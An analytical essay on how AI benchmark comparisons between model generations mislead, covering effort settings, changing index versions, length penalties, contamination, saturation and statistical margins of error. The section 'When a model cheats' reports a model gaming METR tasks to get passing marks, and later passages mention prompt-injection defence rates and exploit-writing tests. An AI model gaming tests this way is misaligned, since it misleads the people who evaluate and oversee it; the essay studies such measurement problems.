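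Launch tables still use labels to describe effort. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports every model at its highest available effort unless noted. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "xhigh" and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at "medium". Anthropic doesn't say on the page whether medium was Carbon's best setting or the only one with a published score. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at "high" and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% at its highest setting. A 20-point lead from a lower setting is impressive, but Fable 5.2 may still have used more computation than Opus 5.5.

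### Separating the model from the budget

Data that Artificial Analysis published in September allow a rough estimate of how much of Fable 5.1's gain came from more computation at test time. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the version of the index then in use, compared with 62 for Fable 5, and used about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
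|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |
| Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
| Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |
| Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 |

Across its five effort settings, Fable 5.1's score rose from 58 to 66 while its token use grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million. That 8-point gain is twice the gain from the change of generation, and Fable 5.1 at low effort scores below Fable 5 at maximum effort.

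Fable 5 must have used about 85 million tokens. If Fable 5.1's score rises linearly with the logarithm of its token count, it would score about 64 with 85 million tokens. On this estimate, about two of the four points come from a better model and two from using more tokens. The linear relationship is an assumption, and all the scores are rounded, so the split could easily be three and one.

Fable 5.1 looks better when the models are compared at equal cost. At xhigh effort, it scores three points higher than Fable 5 and costs 42 cents less per task. The lower cost is partly due to Anthropic's decision to cut its price for rereading stored text by 75%. Without that cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task at maximum effort. If xhigh benefited in proportion, it would have cost about $3.73, more than Fable 5.

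By contrast, more thinking probably doesn't explain the gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in June. The Decoder reports that a full run of the index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7%, or about 3.5 points, higher. The price per token had also doubled, so the two models probably used about the same number of tokens, though each token may have taken more computing. Anthropic's developer account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that even at low or medium effort, Fable 5 often beat earlier models at xhigh in the company's own tests.

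Testing a model at lower effort can also show how much of its lead remains when it uses less computation. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work scored with Elo ratings, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 5 at 1720 at maximum effort, 1693 at xhigh and 1606 at high, and Fable 5 at 1574. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 5 would win about 70% of its pairings with Fable 5 at maximum effort and about 55% at high. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task at maximum effort and $14.26 at xhigh, while Fable 5 cost $22.30. Opus 5 scored higher and cost less at both of those settings, so higher spending can't explain its lead.

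Two models can get the same score at different costs, which a table of scores alone would not show. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra matches Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost per task.

### Fable 5.2 at 65 and at 62

Claude Fable 5.2 went to the top of the same index in November with 65 points. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it passed Gemini 4 Carbon. The 65 is for maximum effort, and thezvi gives 62 for "high". Anthropic also offers xhigh, so "high" appears to be two settings below the top. Any rival within three points of Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is level with it or ahead when Fable 5.2 runs at high. (The 65 isn't a decline from Fable 5.1's 66, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index.)

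Fable 5.2's top score takes a lot of computation. According to Artificial Analysis figures cited in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026), the model takes 45 minutes and costs $26.54 per task. It used 275 million output tokens in all, almost four times the median of competing systems. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 22.2 minutes and $6.24 per task at maximum effort, and 3.6 minutes and $1.42 at low effort.

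The $26.54 is much higher than the token count suggests. At $40 per million, the 275 million output tokens cost $11,000, or about $2 for each of the 5,156 questions in version 5.0 of the index. Input costs extra, but the difference probably comes mainly from the weighting. Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost per question on each test, then weights it by the test's share of the index. In version 5.0, 91 long office tasks count for as much as 3,000 short factual questions, so each office task affects the average about 33 times as much as each factual question. A company with mostly short questions would pay far less than $26.54 for each.

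The 45-minute figure may be too low for some users. The method Artificial Analysis described in August divides the number of output tokens by the model's writing speed and leaves out the wait before the first token, which O'Shei puts at more than four minutes. Neither figure is a problem for work that runs overnight, but the 65 is almost no guide to what someone who needs a reply within five minutes will get.

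thezvi also passes on Anthropic's advice to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, and usually to switch to a bigger model instead of running a smaller one at maximum. So the setting behind most of the launch table isn't the one Anthropic recommends for everyday use.

### When maximum effort is the right setting

Maximum effort, like the best available harness, is a sensible choice for measuring how much harm a model could do, because an attacker with a valuable target will pay for more than medium effort. Pass@k also makes sense for this purpose, because an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works. A method that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A patient with a medical question usually can't check answers this way and depends on the first one being right.

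The highest effort setting may still fall short of the worst case. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis lists xhigh, not max, as Fable 5.1's best setting. A well-funded attacker could also add more attempts, agents and time. OpenAI did this when it tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol spent days trying many lines of attack against browsers and other well-defended software, with separate checks on whether its exploits worked. It found credible memory faults but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was its judgement about which leads to develop, not the breadth of its search. That is some reason to think that twice as many copies wouldn't have succeeded, though it doesn't rule out success with a far larger budget.

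A developer that wants to say how much the danger has grown should still give the old model as large a budget as the new one. The extra computation is sometimes wasted. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra parallel computation, scored 0.0% on the protein-binding test, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. In the same card, however, OpenAI reports a test of designing DNA sequences on which GPT-5.5 scored 13.8%, GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5% and the newer Sol 13.7%. The older model with extra computation scored higher than its successor, although on 550 tasks a gap of that size could be chance.

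Extra computation helps an old model on some tests and not on others, so the developer has to measure the effect. A good start would be to rerun the old model with twice the budget. If its score hardly changes, the smaller budget probably lowered the score little. If the score rises by three points, a reported gain of five points is closer to two.

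## Is it still the same test with the same scoring?

A test consists of tasks, accepted answers and a rule for turning results into a score. Any of these can change while the test keeps its name. An old model's published score is then no longer a fair baseline, even if the harness and budget match.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has changed since its launch. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, released it in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best score then was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43. OpenAI claims 98% on Tier 4 in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra and calls this the limit of what the test can measure. So Astra solved 42 of 43 problems, while the best model at the test's launch had solved two or three of 50.

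No correction to the baseline could explain a rise from 5% to 98%, but changes to the test could explain smaller gaps. Suppose a model solved 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40%. If it failed all seven of the missing problems, the same answers now earn 20 out of 43, or 47%. If it solved all seven, its score drops to 30%. The corrections add more uncertainty, because Epoch's update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and an answer once marked wrong may now be marked right. Epoch can regrade old answers where only the answer key changed, but where the wording of a problem changed, someone has to run the old model again.

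### What the SWE-bench audits found

Leaving a test alone has its own cost, because the faults stay in. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. A model that repaired all 500 bugs properly could therefore score as low as 84%, if its repairs didn't happen to match what the faulty tests expect. (The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, since faulty tests are likely to collect among the ones that models fail.)

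The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The highest scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, the test on which Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points. Faulty tasks can distort such a lead in either direction. In a hypothetical test where a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass fairly, a 12-point lead on the sound tasks would shrink to 10.8 points overall if both models failed all the faulty ones. If the newer model passed the faulty tasks because it had memorised the expected repairs, and the older model failed them, those tasks alone would add 10 points to the newer model's lead.

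### From a tie to an eight-point gap

An index has even more ways to change than a single test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests, and the firm released several versions of it in 2026. These are the scores of three models at maximum effort:

| Version of the index | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use on September 1 | 66 | – | 61 |
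| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| 5.0 | 49 | 57 | – |

Fable 5.1 and Astra tied on version 4.3 when Artificial Analysis introduced it in September, and they were still tied at 53 on a minor revision in October (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*). On version 5.0, Astra leads by eight points, 57 to 49. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists both scores in one ranking, and they match Artificial Analysis' own pages. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* also lists a score of 50 for the model at "xhigh", one point above its score at maximum effort, so the gap between the two models' best settings is seven points.

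The change of tests is enough to explain this. In version 5.0, Artificial Analysis gives 30% of the weight to two new tests, the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. It dropped GDPval-AA, the coding test SciCode and a long-document test called AA-LCR, and halved the weight of GDP.pdf, which asks questions about professional documents. Another 35% goes to revised versions of older tests, such as the hardest 40 problems of CritPt. Only about a third of the index carried over unchanged.

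Some of these changes hurt Fable 5.1, which had been ahead of Astra on SciCode and GDPval-AA. Others hurt Astra, which had the best score on GDP.pdf. I see no sign that the firm was trying to help either company, and it had been planning version 5 for months. But two models with the same average can have very different strengths, so changing the weights can put one ahead even though neither model has changed. Suppose one model scores 60 and 40 on two tests and another scores 50 on both. With equal weights they tie at 50. If the first test gets 70% of the weight, the first model leads by 54 to 50.

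Astra's gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also changed, and much faster. On launch day, in a passage that Willison quotes, Artificial Analysis wrote that Astra "sits beside" Sol. A day later, with version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra four points ahead, and on September 9, with version 4.3, it reported a gain of six points. Within one week, a reader relying on the same firm's measurements of the same two models could have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress, some progress or quite a lot.

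We can see roughly where the six points come from by multiplying Astra's lead on each test by the test's weight:

| Test | Astra's lead over Sol | Weight | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 41 | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | about 8.5 | 5% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |

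These rows make up 40% of the weight and account for about 5.2 of the six points. On the remaining rows, which include large tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, the two models score nearly the same on average.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 had just replaced version 2.1, on which Vals AI measured Astra only 1.5 points ahead of Sol. That lead would have added 0.15 points to the index, while the new version adds 1.9. The replacement alone could therefore account for nearly all of the rise from four points to six, though the published gains are rounded and Vals AI uses its own harness. Artificial Analysis says in a post reproduced by The Code that it also switched harnesses, from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, and that the new version of the test has different limits on time and computing. Harder tasks therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

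### Converting between versions

Subtracting the average drop among older models is not a reliable way to convert scores from one version of the test to another. Between September 1 and version 4.3, Opus 5 and Fable 5 each dropped by 12 points, Fable 5.1 by 13 and Sol by 14. Astra, the model people wanted to know about, dropped by only eight if "beside" Sol means a launch-day score of about 61. Subtracting the average drop from that score would have predicted 48, but Astra scored 53.

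A chart of the index's top scores that didn't account for version changes would show AI getting slightly worse over a year in which it improved enormously. The Decoder reports that version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50. The record then climbed to 66 by September 1, fell to 53 with version 4.3, and stood at 65 in November after Fable 5.2 came out. Costs also vary with the version. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on the index of September 1, $7.63 on version 4.3 and $12.99 in the version 5 ranking that Tom's Hardware reported, mainly because the newer tests require longer work.

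Elo ratings need particular care because their baseline can change. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GDPval-AA with a second version and set a new baseline for its ratings. Fable 5 had scored 1,932 on the old scale. When Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 1,853 on the new scale and reported a gain of 130 over Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at about 1,723 on that scale. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's score with the older number in Anthropic's June card would wrongly conclude that it was 79 points worse than Fable 5.

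Ratings can drift without an announced change of scale, because each rating depends on which other models are in the pool. Opus 5's rating on AA-Briefcase fell from 1,720 in the summer to 1,685 by September 1, while Fable 5's moved by at most two points. In version 4.2, the firm re-anchored the scale to make ratings steadier as new models arrive.

Smaller fixes to the grading also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly across the board. In version 4.2, it corrected errors in the AA-LCR answer key and stopped SciCode from failing programs that were correct but slow. Such fixes are worth making even if they disrupt a trend, but unless the old scores are recalculated too, the change in grading will look like an improvement in the models.

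It is safest to record scores from different versions of a test separately. For an online gallery of AI models, Raschka (2026) stores version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores in separate fields and enters "N/A" for a model without a version 5.0 score, even when it has an older one.

A more ambitious approach is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can put models that were run on different tests on one scale if enough models were run on both. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses it for a separate Progress Index. However, the simplest form of the method assumes a single general ability, and Fable 5.1 and Astra went from a tie to an eight-point gap, which suggests that their abilities differ in kind.

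### HealthBench and the length of an answer

The scoring rule can decide a comparison even when tasks and answers stay exactly the same. HealthBench grades health advice against a list of criteria written for each question. A longer answer has more chances to meet them, so a model can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI corrects for this with a penalty for length:

adjusted score = original score − 2.99 × (mean length − 2,000) / 500

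Lengths are in characters. A model that averages fewer than 2,000 gets a bonus instead of a penalty. For two of OpenAI's models it works out like this:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Mean length | 2,313 | 1,760 |
| Adjustment | −1.9 | +1.4 |
| Adjusted score | 56.5 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 1.5 points before the length adjustment and trails by 1.8 after it. This reversal depends on the size of the penalty. The 2,000-character reference point has no effect, because moving it shifts both models' scores equally. The models would tie at a penalty of about 1.36 points per 500 characters, and any larger penalty puts Astra ahead. OpenAI's penalty is more than twice that, so a small change to it wouldn't undo the reversal, but someone who considered the extra detail useful to patients could reasonably set a lower penalty and prefer GPT-5.5.

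OpenAI has a good reason to adjust scores for length. Without a penalty, a developer could gain points by training its model to ramble, which would make the product worse for customers. OpenAI also publishes both scores and the response lengths, so anyone can recalculate the adjusted scores. But a fixed penalty per character applies equally to needless paragraphs and vital warnings. And since models aren't told about the penalty, the adjusted score estimates what they would have scored at equal length, which may differ from how they would perform if asked to be brief.

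HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, has a lower penalty of 1.47 points. Astra beats GPT-5.5 on it by 68.2 to 57.2 before the adjustment and by 64.7 to 51.8 after it. This result is a more reliable guide to whether Astra gives better medical answers, because Astra leads with or without the length penalty. OpenAI also recommends this version because it found that gains on it predict gains on its other private health tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench do.

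All the Astra figures here are from after OpenAI corrected its misconfigured test. It replaced the original values on September 22, 19 days after publishing the card, and also updated some alignment tests that day. It revised Astra's figures but not the older models', which changed every comparison between them. The change log gives neither the old values nor the faulty setting, so anyone who copied the table before the correction can't tell from the log how far off their copy is.

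### Partial credit and perfect answers

AutomationBench-AA gives a model partial credit for each objective it completes in a business workflow, but no credit if it breaks a rule it was given. Astra scores 68.5% on this measure. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of workflows in which a model completed every objective without breaking a rule, which is 41.6% for Astra and 32.1% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own AutomationBench figure for Fable 5.1, 31.4%, appears to use this stricter scoring. Comparing it with Astra's 68.5% would give OpenAI a 37-point lead, although the lead is only 9.5 points when both models are scored on the stricter measure.

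Strict rules can also magnify small differences. On GDP.pdf, a model gets credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion, and there are 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or nearly 13 each. If a model meets each criterion with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer right with probability

q^12.75

A model that meets each criterion 90% of the time would meet all of them about 26% of the time, and at 91.7% it would do so about 33% of the time. Artificial Analysis reported 26.2% for Fable 5.1 and 33.2% for Astra, so a seven-point lead could come from a difference of less than two points per criterion. This estimate is rough, because the criteria for one document surely aren't independent, and a model that misreads a table may fail several at once. The seven-point lead matters to someone who needs a flawless report, but someone who will check and fix the draft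 anyway will notice much less difference.

### When a model cheats

METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol are the most extreme case of a scoring rule deciding a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated, meaning that it got a passing mark without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate for the same model depends on what to do with those runs:

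| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. A few extra successes from cheating can cause a gap this large because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model already does well on the longest tasks, a few more successes flatten the end of the curve and move the crossing far beyond the length of any task METR has tested. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so neither of the two larger numbers can be taken literally.

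Each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated makes an assumption about what it could have done. Counting them as failures is right for measuring how often the model does the work, but it understates ability if the model took shortcuts on tasks it could have completed honestly. Leaving them out assumes the model would have succeeded on those tasks about as often as on others of similar length, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, and that seems likely to me. Counting them as successes measures how good the model is at getting a passing mark. That ability is worrying in its own right, but it is a poor measure of how long a task one can hand over.

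A comparison between generations has to use the same rule for scoring cheating in both models, and even then the rule may affect them very differently. Suppose an older model never cheats and succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, while a newer one succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. The older model's success rate is 40% under any rule. The newer model's is 40% if cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes, so all of the apparent progress may depend on the rule.

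METR's correction of March 2026 slowed its measured growth trend because it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. An equal percentage cut for every model would have left the growth rate unchanged. For example, if an old model has a horizon of 60 minutes and one released a year later has 240, the doubling time is six months. If a correction takes 20% off the newer model's horizon and nothing off the older one's, the newer horizon falls to 192 minutes and the doubling time rises to a little over seven months. Doubling times based on METR's January 2026 figures are therefore shorter than the corrected figures support.

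### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It distorts comparisons across generations most, because it usually favors the newer model. Only models trained after a test comes out can have seen it in training, and the longer the questions have been online, the more copies, solutions and discussions a developer can accidentally collect. Astra's knowledge runs to April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so any test public well before then may have ended up in its training data.

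If a model would honestly solve a share s of the tasks, and it remembers the answers to a share c, chosen at random, its score is

s + c × (1 − s)

Suppose two equally good models would each solve 50% of a test's problems without having seen them before. The older one finished training before the test existed, so it scores 50%. The newer one has memorized a fifth of the answers and scores 60%. The table shows a ten-point improvement that would not carry over to new work. Training on a discussion of which approach works may also be enough to raise a model's score, even if the model can't recite the answer.

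Keeping the tasks private is the strongest defence. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index that relies on hidden material to 40% in version 4.2. The share was 45% in version 4.3 and, adding up the weights, 60% in version 5.0. "Private" doesn't always mean the questions are hidden here, since on the original CritPt only the solutions were. Running a private test can also expose the questions, because the tester sends every one to the developer's servers. That is why ARC Prize balked at Anthropic's data-retention rule for Fable 5. Outsiders also can't look for faulty questions in a test they can't see. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, its 82 faulty problems might never have come to light.

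A private test set is especially useful alongside a comparable public one. For example, if a new model beat its predecessor by 15 points on the public tasks but by only seven on the private ones, contamination could well explain the other eight. Differences in difficulty between the two sets mostly cancel out because both models were tested on both.

Another defence against contamination is to write new tasks after the models have finished training, as MathArena does by taking problems from recent papers. But new tasks make it a different test. If a developer tests this year's model on new questions and copies last year's score for the old model, any change in difficulty will skew the comparison. The developer has to test the old model on the new questions too, which is easy only while that model is still running.

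Some authors also mark their test files with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove the documents that contain it. If a tester gets a model to complete the string, that is good evidence that the files were in the training data. Adding a string takes little effort and is worth doing, but it relies on developers to do the filtering. It also fails when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string, so a model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the answers.

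### Little room at the top

Saturation hides progress where contamination invents it. As models near the top of a test, there are fewer tasks left for a better one to win. The following invented example uses the simplest model from item response theory, in which the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the task. Each generation improves by exactly the same amount:

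| Generation | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |

The gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3 on the easy test, so progress seems to be slowing, but they grow from 3 points to 7, 15 and 23 on the hard test, so it seems to be speeding up. People on either side of the debate about whether AI is speeding up or slowing down can therefore find a benchmark that supports their view.

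When scores are close to 100%, the failure rate is often more informative than the score. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack a model, the defence success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The score rose by less than four points, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Failures became about 18 times rarer, which matters a great deal to a company whose model reads thousands of emails a day.

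Astra leads Sol by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but by only 1.5 on version 2.1, where Sol already scores about 86% and the ceiling limits how far ahead Astra can be. Under the formula above, a 19-point gap on version 4.0 corresponds to a gap of about seven points on version 2.1, so the ceiling explains a large part of the shrinkage but not all of it. The rest of the drop, from seven points to 1.5, must come from something else, such as the kind of tasks, the harness, the time limits or chance.

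The real ceiling may also be below 100%, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified suggest. OpenAI thinks the older HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the points still missing reflect the grading more than the models. On the HealthBench Consensus subset, all five models in the Astra card score between 95.1% and 95.6%, with GPT-5.5 a tenth of a point above Astra. The same five range from 51.8 to 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, so the close Consensus scores don't show that OpenAI's models have stopped improving at medicine.

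A perfect score gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, where Sol scored 78.5%. Astra's successor can't score higher even if it is far more dangerous, so developers can no longer use ExploitBench to track increases in danger from one generation to the next. ExploitGym still leaves room for higher scores, with Astra at 42.4% and Sol at 30.3%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the tests used to measure it, and that the gap between the top models is shrinking. Saturated tests probably account for some of that narrowing. Developers and testers respond by retiring them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests of hidden instructions for this reason, and Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September. This is sensible, but it ends the run of comparable scores, and a replacement test has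 no scores for older models unless someone runs them on it. Artificial Analysis ran Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Without that result, Astra's 59.1% would have looked like a steep fall from the 87% that Vals AI measured on version 2.1.

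## When is a difference between two models larger than chance?

Even when a developer tests two models with the same tasks, harness, budget and grader, a three-point lead for the new model may be partly due to chance. A different set of similar tasks might have suited the old model better. A model's output is also partly random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. An AI grader may also pass an answer once and reject the same answer later.

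The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if someone repeated the measurement with new tasks and answers. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, a distance called the margin of error. If testers repeated the measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

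*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from an unlimited set of similar tasks. This assumption is generous, because test designers choose their tasks and drop the ones that don't work. But without some such assumption, a score describes only the particular tasks in the test, and few readers care about those. The intervals also leave out any error that affects every run alike, such as a grader that always rejects correct answers in an unusual format.

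### One pair of averages, several margins

Take an invented test of 500 tasks, on which the old model solves 400 (80%) and the new one 415 (83%). For a success rate p on n tasks,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which gives 1.79 points for the old model and 1.68 for the new one. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.68²) = 2.45 points. The three-point gain would then have a margin of about 4.8 points, and the new model might well be no better.

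But both models had the same tasks. Tasks that both solve, or both fail, can't explain a difference between them. A paired comparison therefore looks only at the tasks where the result changed. If the new model solves g tasks that the old one failed, and fails l tasks that the old one solved, then

standard error of the gain = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

In each row of this table, the averages are still 80% and 83%:

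| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Margin | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.1 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| 83 | 68 | 4.8 | −1.8 to 7.8 |

The gain is larger than chance with 25 tasks gained and 10 lost, but falls just short with 40 gained and 25 lost. The last row approximates the case where the two models' successes are unrelated, and its margin matches the one for separate samples.

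Another check is to treat each changed task as a coin flip, equally likely to favour either model if the two are equally good. A split at least as lopsided as 25 to 10 would then come up about 1.7% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 40 to 25 about 8% of the time. The second split misses the usual 5% cutoff, but that isn't evidence that the models are equal, and the best estimate of the gain is still three points.

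So the two averages alone can't show whether the new model is better, because they are compatible with any margin from 1.5 points (15 tasks gained and none lost) to 5.3. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference with its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' results on individual tasks. In the example, the correlation would be 0.77 in the first row and 0.57 in the second, and a reader could work out the margin from the averages and the correlation. A developer that copied its baseline from a rival's card usually can't calculate the correlation, because that requires both models' results on each task.

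### Repeated attempts and related tasks

Running each task several times averages out randomness in the model's answers, but not in the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller, the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and two-thirds of the variance in a single run comes from randomness in the answers. Two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

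If the same proportions held for the example with 40 tasks gained and 25 lost, running each model five times per task would reduce the margin from 3.1 points to about 2.2. If the gain stayed at three points, it would then be larger than chance.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At zero temperature, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question is always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. The score becomes repeatable, but it depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

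Repeated attempts at a task also don't count as extra tasks. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had the model write four solutions to each of the six problems in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24, and human experts gave full marks to the one solution per problem that they graded. A model able to solve 88% of such problems would solve 24 different ones in a row only about 5% of the time. A model able to solve just 61% would have the same chance of solving six in a row. Four correct solutions to one problem mostly show that the model can solve that problem, so the result is much closer to six successes than to 24.

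Many tests ask several questions about the same text, and statisticians call such groups of questions clusters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller calculated an Anthropic model's standard error as 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent, and 1.34 points after allowing for the clusters. By that measure, the 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

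Accounting for clustering can also overturn a paired result. Suppose the 500 tasks in the invented example come from 100 software projects, with five tasks each. Suppose also that the new model's 25 gains cover every task in five projects, and its 10 losses cover every task in two others. The evidence is then five projects where the new model did better and two where it did worse, and the margin of error grows from 2.3 points to about 5.2, which is larger than the model's 3-point lead.

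A published standard error may leave out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks, as Anthropic's 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 seems to. With 66 tasks and scores near 50%, one run would have a standard error of about 6 points, and under Miller's assumptions five attempts per task would reduce it only to about 4. Anthropic's figure therefore probably measures how much the score would vary if the model repeated the same 66 tasks. That helps in judging whether two testers' results disagree, but it understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on other tasks.

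### Small tests

On a test of 43 problems, like the current FrontierMath Tier 4, each problem is worth 2.3 points. If a new model solves five problems that the old one failed and loses none, it gains 11.6 points. Five coin flips would all land the same way about 6% of the time, so this gain is not significant at the usual 5% level. Under the square-root formula, the margin is 9.6 points and the gain would wrongly count as significant, because the formula is an approximation that works poorly when few results change. With no losses, the new model would need six wins, a gain of 14 points, to reach significance.

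Decimals can make small tests look more precise than they are. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on 49 ArXivMath problems, with four attempts at each. That is 178 and 179 correct answers out of 196, a difference of one answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.73% would be 170 out of 196. Opus 5's lead of about four points therefore equals two problems, but with one attempt per problem, a score near 90% on 49 independent problems has a margin of error of about 8 points.

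The result is less clear on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in science and engineering. Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Sol in the same harness and on the same machines, with five attempts per task for Opus 5, and they scored 44.4% and 37.5%. If the variances resemble Miller's illustrative ones and Sol also had five attempts, the paired margin of error would be about 9.6 points, more than the 6.9-point lead. Opus 5 may well be better on these 74 tasks but might not lead on a new set of similar ones. Its 25.7-point lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7%, is much larger than that margin.

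Testers can work out in advance how many tasks they need. For a comparison with one formula,

n = 7.85 × (V + A/a + B/b) / d²

The number of tasks needed to detect a gap of size d between two models is 7.85 × (V + A/a + B/b) / d². V is the variance across tasks of the real difference between the models, A and B are the variances of each model's answers to the same task, and a and b are the numbers of attempts each model gets per task. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. Miller finds that if V is 1/9 and the answers don't vary, detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 tasks. If A and B are each 1/6 and each model gets one attempt per task, it takes about 3,900. Detecting a one-point gap takes nine times as many tasks, because d is squared.

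Most tests of AI agents are far smaller. The nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed have between 33 and 307 tasks each. Under the same assumptions, a test with 300 tasks could reliably detect a gap of 5.4 points if the answers didn't vary, and 11 points with a single attempt per task. (More tasks would still leave the variation between harnesses.)

A test with thousands of tasks can also give an uncertain result if the behaviour it counts is rare. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol on matched tasks. How certain that result is depends on the number of flags. A fall from 15 flags to 7 could easily be chance, but a fall from 150 to 70 could not if the flags were independent.

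### Forty rows in one table

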